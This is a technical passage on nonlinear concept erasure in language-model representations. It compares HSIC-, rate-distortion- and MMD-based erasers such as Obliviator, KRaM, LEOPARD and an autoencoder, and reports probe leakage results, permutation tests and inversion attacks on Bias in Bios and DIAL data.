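The most common measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Galstyan and colleagues used as a penalty in domain generalization. It uses one kernel for representations and one for concept values, and each kernel stands for a list of features, as in a kernel classifier. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each representation feature and each concept feature.

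For a concept with two values, let the concept kernel be 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. If a share p of people belong to group P, then

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD²

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the distance between the average features of groups P and Q. The kernel gives this distance without anyone having to list the features:

MMD² = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 · (average similarity between P and Q)

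In the earlier example of the narrow and wide groups, the best logistic regression was a constant. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the average similarity is 0.577 within the narrow group, 0.333 within the wide group and 0.408 between them. MMD² is therefore about 0.094, and HSIC is about 0.012. With a linear kernel both would be zero, because the group means are equal.

Akbari and colleagues estimate HSIC from n examples with the formula

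HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

K is the n × n table of similarities between representations, L is the same table for concept values, and H is a matrix that centres these tables by subtracting row and column averages. The formula multiplies the centred similarity of each pair of examples' representations by the centred similarity of their concept values, then averages over all pairs. The estimate is large when people of the same gender tend to have more similar representations than people of different genders.

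MMD is also the distance d_F from the theory of adversaries, where F is the set of functions with kernel norm at most 1. The best function in F is given by a formula that scores each vector by its average similarity to P minus its average similarity to Q. Lowering HSIC therefore amounts to training against an adversary that gives its best response at every step, so the encoder and adversary cannot get stuck in a cycle of reacting to each other, as they could in ordinary adversarial training.

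A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average features. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but linear and polynomial kernels are not, because they compare only finitely many averages. With a characteristic kernel, zero HSIC implies zero MMD, so the groups have the same average features and therefore the same distribution. The representation then contains no information about the group, so no probe of any family can beat a constant guess.

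Linear erasure inside a Gaussian kernel's feature space does not give this guarantee, because it edits the features of the original vector, whereas an HSIC eraser computes the features of the vector that the attacker will receive. For the erased pair (Z, 2.5) from the earlier example, the Gaussian HSIC is still 0.012. Akbari and colleagues try to hide the concept whatever features an attacker computes afterwards. This harder problem has no closed-form solution, so they train a network.

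### How a leak can survive a small HSIC

Developers can only estimate HSIC from a sample, and the standard estimate is above zero on average even when the two groups have the same distribution. If both groups followed the narrow distribution, 1,000 examples would give an average estimate of about 0.0002, and sampling noise could easily hide a weak real dependence.

HSIC is also a squared quantity, so small values can correspond to noticeable leaks. For two equal groups, an HSIC of 0.0000125 means an MMD of 0.01. By the transfer rule, a probe whose function is 20 times larger than F allows could still reach 60% balanced accuracy.

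An encoder can even lower HSIC without removing any information. Dividing every value in the example by 10 lowers HSIC from 0.012 to 0.00007, because a kernel of fixed width then treats all the values as similar. A probe can undo this by multiplying by 10. Both Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues prevent the problem by normalising each vector before they apply the kernel.

HSIC with a Gaussian kernel gives little weight to fine patterns. For a kernel of width σ, a difference between the groups that repeats at distance T has the weight exp(−2π²σ²/T²). When T equals σ, that is about 3 billionths of the weight of a very broad difference. If men and women occupied alternate thin stripes of the representation space, a probe that had learned the stripes could separate them perfectly, while HSIC would barely change. An encoder can produce something like this by interleaving the groups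 instead of giving them the same distribution. A narrower kernel would detect the stripes but would need more data, because few examples would be close enough to count as similar.

### Rate distortion and density matching

Two erasers used a different quantity, the number of bits needed to store the representations with an error of at most ε. For n vectors of d numbers, stacked as the rows of a matrix Z, this rate is

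R(Z) = ½ · log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) · ZZᵀ)

The rate-distortion of a set of vectors grows as they spread out in more directions. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) introduces FaRM, which trains a network to spread out the representations within each concept group, so that closeness no longer indicates a shared group. Trial and error showed that a four-layer network was enough for word vectors and biographies, but the DIAL tweets needed seven layers.

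Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, extended the idea to concepts with continuous values. Their eraser, KRaM, maximises

R(Z | K) − λ · |R(Z) − b|

R(Z | K) is the rate after multiplying each entry of ZZᵀ by the similarity of the two examples' concept values, which is 1 or 0 for a categorical concept. The number b is the rate of the original representations. KRaM uses the second term to keep the volume of the cloud of points roughly constant. Without this term, the cloud could expand and leave the groups separable by a curved boundary. Shrinking the cloud instead would hide the concept but destroy most other information.

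Unlike zero HSIC, a high score on this objective does not imply independence. For a categorical concept, multiplying every vector in one group by −1 leaves R(Z | K) and R(Z), and therefore the score, unchanged. If every vector had a positive first coordinate before the flip, the sign of that coordinate would identify the group perfectly afterwards. KRaM therefore depends on the network finding a solution that does not reveal the concept, and only a probe can show whether it did.

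Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to MMD. Their eraser, LEOPARD, is an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions, chosen to minimise the MMD between the groups. They sum five Gaussian kernels, with widths from one eighth to twice the average distance between vectors, so the measure responds to both fine and broad differences. The best version applies LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone had trouble removing strong linear signals.

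They tested the three erasers with neural probes from a standard software library. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the column headings show the accuracy of always guessing the same class.

| Eraser | Gender, GloVe words (50.0) | Gender, Bias in Bios (53.5) | Profession, Bias in Bios (33.5) | Race, DIAL (50.0) | Sentiment, DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
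| FaRM | 52.7 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 51.8 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 70.2 |

LEOPARD did best on the biographies, where it kept 150 of 768 dimensions. It did worst on the tweets, even when it kept only 15 of 300. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to its restriction to linear maps, which can remove a nonlinearly encoded concept only by deleting whole dimensions.

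They also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the concept labels with a probe's help, which is higher when the concept is harder to learn. On the biographies, it took 237 kilobits after FaRM and 192 after LEOPARD, but a fully trained probe still predicted gender better after FaRM. An eraser can therefore make a concept harder to learn than another eraser does, yet leave more of it for a fully trained probe to recover.

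### Obliviator's two alternating steps

Akbari and colleagues based their eraser, Obliviator, on HSIC. It repeats two steps, starting from the original representation X. Let Xᵢ be the input to round i, Z the encoder's output, C the concept and Y the task label.

1. **Train an encoder.** A small network with one hidden layer of 256 units learns to minimise

   HSIC(Z, C) − τ₁ · HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ · HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃ · HSIC(Z, Y)

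The first term removes the concept, and the others preserve information about the original representation, the current input and the task. Without task labels, the last term drops out.

2. **Rearrange what is left.** Among the kernel's functions of Z, the method looks for those that have zero covariance with the concept and the highest covariance with X, Xᵢ and Y. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. The outputs of the best functions become the input to the next round.

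On its own, the second step is linear erasure in a kernel's feature space and has the weakness described above. The next round corrects for this by measuring dependence again on a new encoder's output. The second step also makes task information easier for that encoder to extract and keep. Akbari and colleagues include X and Xᵢ even when they have task labels because HSIC sums many separate patterns of dependence, and an encoder that discards the weaker ones may lose task information that is weakly related to Y but more strongly related to X.

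Computing the similarity between every pair of biographies is impractical when there are hundreds of thousands of them, so Akbari and colleagues use random Fourier features, a few thousand random sine and cosine functions whose dot products approximate the Gaussian kernel. A finite list of features is never characteristic, so zero covariance with 1,500 random features does not imply independence, even in the population, although it is a much broader condition than equal means.

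They tested whether the rounds were necessary by training a single encoder, with either one or four hidden layers, on the first step alone. Its leakage fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated without reaching the baseline. With four layers, neural probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. After the researchers applied the second step to the same representations, retrained neural probes matched the support vector machine, so the original representations had contained gender information in a form that neural probes could not learn.

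This is the clearest recorded case of an eraser that passes a test with one classifier family and fails with another. It is also what we would expect if the encoder had interleaved the two groups at a finer scale than its kernel could measure. Akbari and colleagues warn that an eraser may be reversible if it only shuffles examples between the groups, and that the groups' distributions have to match.

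### How far earlier erasers fell short

After this experience, Akbari and colleagues attacked every eraser with ten probes: a network with two hidden layers, trained from three random starts, and a Gaussian support vector machine with seven settings. They reported the highest score of the ten. Besides INLP, FaRM and KRaM, the comparison included a kernel method and Adversarial Scrubbing, which retrains the language model against a learned adversary. Obliviator brought the strongest probe close to the majority baseline on all three datasets. The best earlier method left 8 to 14 points of leakage, depending on the dataset and on whether the developers had already fine-tuned BERT for the task:

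| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | 12 points | 12 points |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 9 points | 13 points |
| Bias in Bios | 8 points | 14 points |

Saillenfest and Lemberger had found less than 3 points of leakage after KRaM on Bias in Bios with ordinary BERT representations. The two teams ran KRaM separately, so their settings may differ, but the stronger probes are a likely reason for the gap.

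Akbari and colleagues then tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers on Obliviator's output for Bias in Bios. Neither recovered more gender information than the original ten probes. The five-layer network's accuracy on its own training examples also fell almost to chance as erasure progressed. A large network can often memorise its training labels even when it learns nothing general, so this low accuracy suggests that the two groups had become closely mixed. It does not prove that their distributions were equal, and Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that Obliviator has no theoretical guarantee of optimal erasure.

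The loss in task accuracy depended heavily on the correlation between concept and task. One experiment varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, with the opposite split for sad tweets, and erased race until a probe for it scored 55%. With a balanced split, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

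### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

Simai and colleagues argue that HSIC is suitable for removing the concept but not for preserving the other information. Zero HSIC and zero mutual information both mean independence, but a high HSIC with the original representation does not guarantee that much information survives, because rescaling changes HSIC but not mutual information. They replaced Obliviator's preservation terms with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it.

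The encoder e turns a representation x into a code z of 512 numbers, which is the erased representation. The decoder d receives the code *and* the true concept value c, and tries to reproduce x. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), C)

Because the decoder already has the concept, the code does not need to contain it, but it must carry everything else in x for the reconstruction to be accurate. Training needs no task labels, adversary or alternating steps. On Bias in Bios with BERT, training took about 9 minutes, compared with a projected 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator without task labels.

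A theorem describes the ideal outcome. When Z is independent of C,

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The last term is the remaining uncertainty about the original vector given both the code and the concept. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, so Z retains H(X | C), the maximum for any deterministic code independent of C. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

The protection against probes comes entirely from the theorem's condition that Z is independent of C. The theorem adds that no other code independent of C would keep more information. It does not show that training reaches independence, and Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover the training procedure.

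### When the rest of the input depends on the concept

The theorem also assumes that the original representation combines the concept with a second variable, U, that contains everything else and is independent of the concept. Real data often violate this assumption. In Bias in Bios, for example, U would include profession, which is correlated with gender.

Suppose a representation contains only gender and profession, and that 60% of women and 20% of men are nurses, while everyone else is a surgeon. Perfect reconstruction requires different codes for nurses and surgeons of the same gender. The two codes would then cover 60% and 40% of women, but 20% and 80% of men. No assignment of codes makes the women's shares match the men's, so the code cannot both be independent of gender and allow perfect reconstruction.

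If 40% of men were nurses, both conditions could hold and the code could still be the useless one described earlier, which female nurses share with male surgeons. Meeting the theorem's conditions therefore doesn't ensure a useful code.

Simai and colleagues simulated violations of the assumption. Their artificial data had three content variables, one of which they tied more and more closely to a concept with four values. A neural probe's accuracy in predicting the concept stayed at about 25%, which is chance, even when the content variable fully determined the concept. The two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code, while the related one became gradually less so. In this small simulation, which used only one kind of probe, violating the assumption reduced utility rather than causing leakage.

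A code that is independent of the concept protects it only against an attacker who has no other information. He and colleagues prove that if the task label and the concept are correlated, and the code is independent of the concept but informative about the label, then anyone who knows the label can learn something about the concept from the code. This can also happen when the label and the concept are uncorrelated. Let the label Y and the concept C be independent coin tosses, and let the code Z be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Z is independent of C, but Z and Y together determine C exactly. A hospital that released patient records with a concept erased, together with the patients' diagnoses, would be exposed to this attack, however well the erasure worked on the records alone.

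### Results on Bias in Bios

On real representations, the autoencoder kept far more task information than Obliviator at the same level of leakage. The main probe was a network with five hidden layers.

| Language model | Gender accuracy (baseline 53.7%) | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
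| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

For each method, Simai and colleagues trained five erasers and reported the one with the best balance of utility and leakage. This selection makes every method look somewhat better, but it is unlikely to explain an advantage of 13 to 18 points on BERT. On Llama, the methods were compared with more than 9 points of leakage remaining, so the result is little evidence of how much nearly complete erasure would reduce utility.

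Leakage also depended on when training stopped. Between 200 and 500 passes through the BERT data, gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7%, and profession accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3%. A stronger penalty on HSIC reduced leakage only slightly further.

### Three other probe families

Simai and colleagues attacked the same kind of code with a four-layer network, a Gaussian support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each example the most common label among the training examples closest to it. The table shows each probe's accuracy on the concept.

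| Probe | Bias in Bios | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

They conclude that their main findings do not depend on the type of probe. This holds reasonably well for Bias in Bios, where the three results are within 2.5 points of each other. But on DIAL-Mention, measured leakage was 7.2 points with nearest neighbours and only 2.8 with the network, so testing only with the network would have underestimated the leak by more than half.

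Nearest-neighbour classifiers rely on very local patterns, to which a wide Gaussian kernel is least sensitive. The result is consistent with an encoder that mixed the groups well at broad scales but less well at fine ones. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. Retraining the eraser with narrower kernels could test it by showing whether the advantage of nearest neighbours disappears.

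The panel is much stronger evidence than a single probe because its members fail for different reasons. A network may get stuck in training, whereas nearest neighbours need no training but work poorly when the signal is spread over many dimensions. The panel still gives only a lower bound on leakage. On DIAL-Sentiment, where the groups are unequal in size, a leak can have no effect on accuracy.

### A permutation test for independence

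To look for dependence without training a probe, Simai and colleagues used a permutation test on held-out tweets. They computed HSIC between the codes and the dialect labels, this time with the exact kernel, then shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed it after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between code and label, so the shuffled values show what HSIC values to expect under independence. The test rejects independence if the real value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples of each size.

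| Dataset and representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention, original BERT | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-Mention, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the erased codes were independent of dialect, the test would reject independence in about one subsample in 20 by chance at every size. Four or more rejections would occur only 1.6% of the time, and ten or more almost never. The codes are therefore not independent of dialect, so they do not meet the theorem's central condition. On DIAL-Sentiment, the test detected a dependence that hardly showed in the probes' accuracies.

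The dependence was still much weaker than before, with held-out HSIC falling by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment. But these reductions do not determine an attacker's accuracy, because a small HSIC is compatible with widely varying amounts of leakage.

The absence of rejections at 1,000 tweets is weak evidence that erasure succeeded. On DIAL-Mention, nearest neighbours reached 57.3%, and about 300 test tweets are enough to confirm a leak of that size once a probe is trained. The permutation test did not detect the leak in any of 20 subsamples of 1,000 tweets. It tests for differences in any direction, with no training to narrow the search, so it needs more data than a trained probe needs at test time. It also uses the same kind of kernel as the eraser, so it may miss the same fine patterns.

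### Undoing an edit

An attacker who knows how an eraser works may be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues examined this for steering, which changes a concept rather than removing it. Their decoder steers a representation when given a concept value other than the true one. They edited the final-layer representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, then trained new probes to recover whether the original prompt was toxic. Before any edit, a probe reached 86.8%, compared with 50% by chance and 71.4% from the prompt's topic alone.

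One of the edits was MiMiC, an older method that uses a linear map and a shift to match one group's mean and covariance to the other's. New probes recovered toxicity from the edited representations with 71.3% accuracy, about what the topic alone would give. After the researchers applied the inverse of the map, the probes reached 84.9%, which is 13.6 points higher and close to the original 86.8%. An invertible edit cannot destroy information, so MiMiC had only made toxicity harder for the probes to learn, which a test of the edited representations alone would not have shown.

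The autoencoder's edit left toxicity recoverable with 77.1% accuracy, which is higher than MiMiC's figure before inversion and lower than its figure afterwards. Because each representation passes through a code of 512 numbers, the edit has no exact inverse, so the researchers repeat the 77.1% for the "undone" version rather than reporting the result of a stronger attack. Song and Shmatikov's conversion attack on adversarially trained encoders did not need an exact inverse, and an attacker could try the same on the autoencoder's codes.
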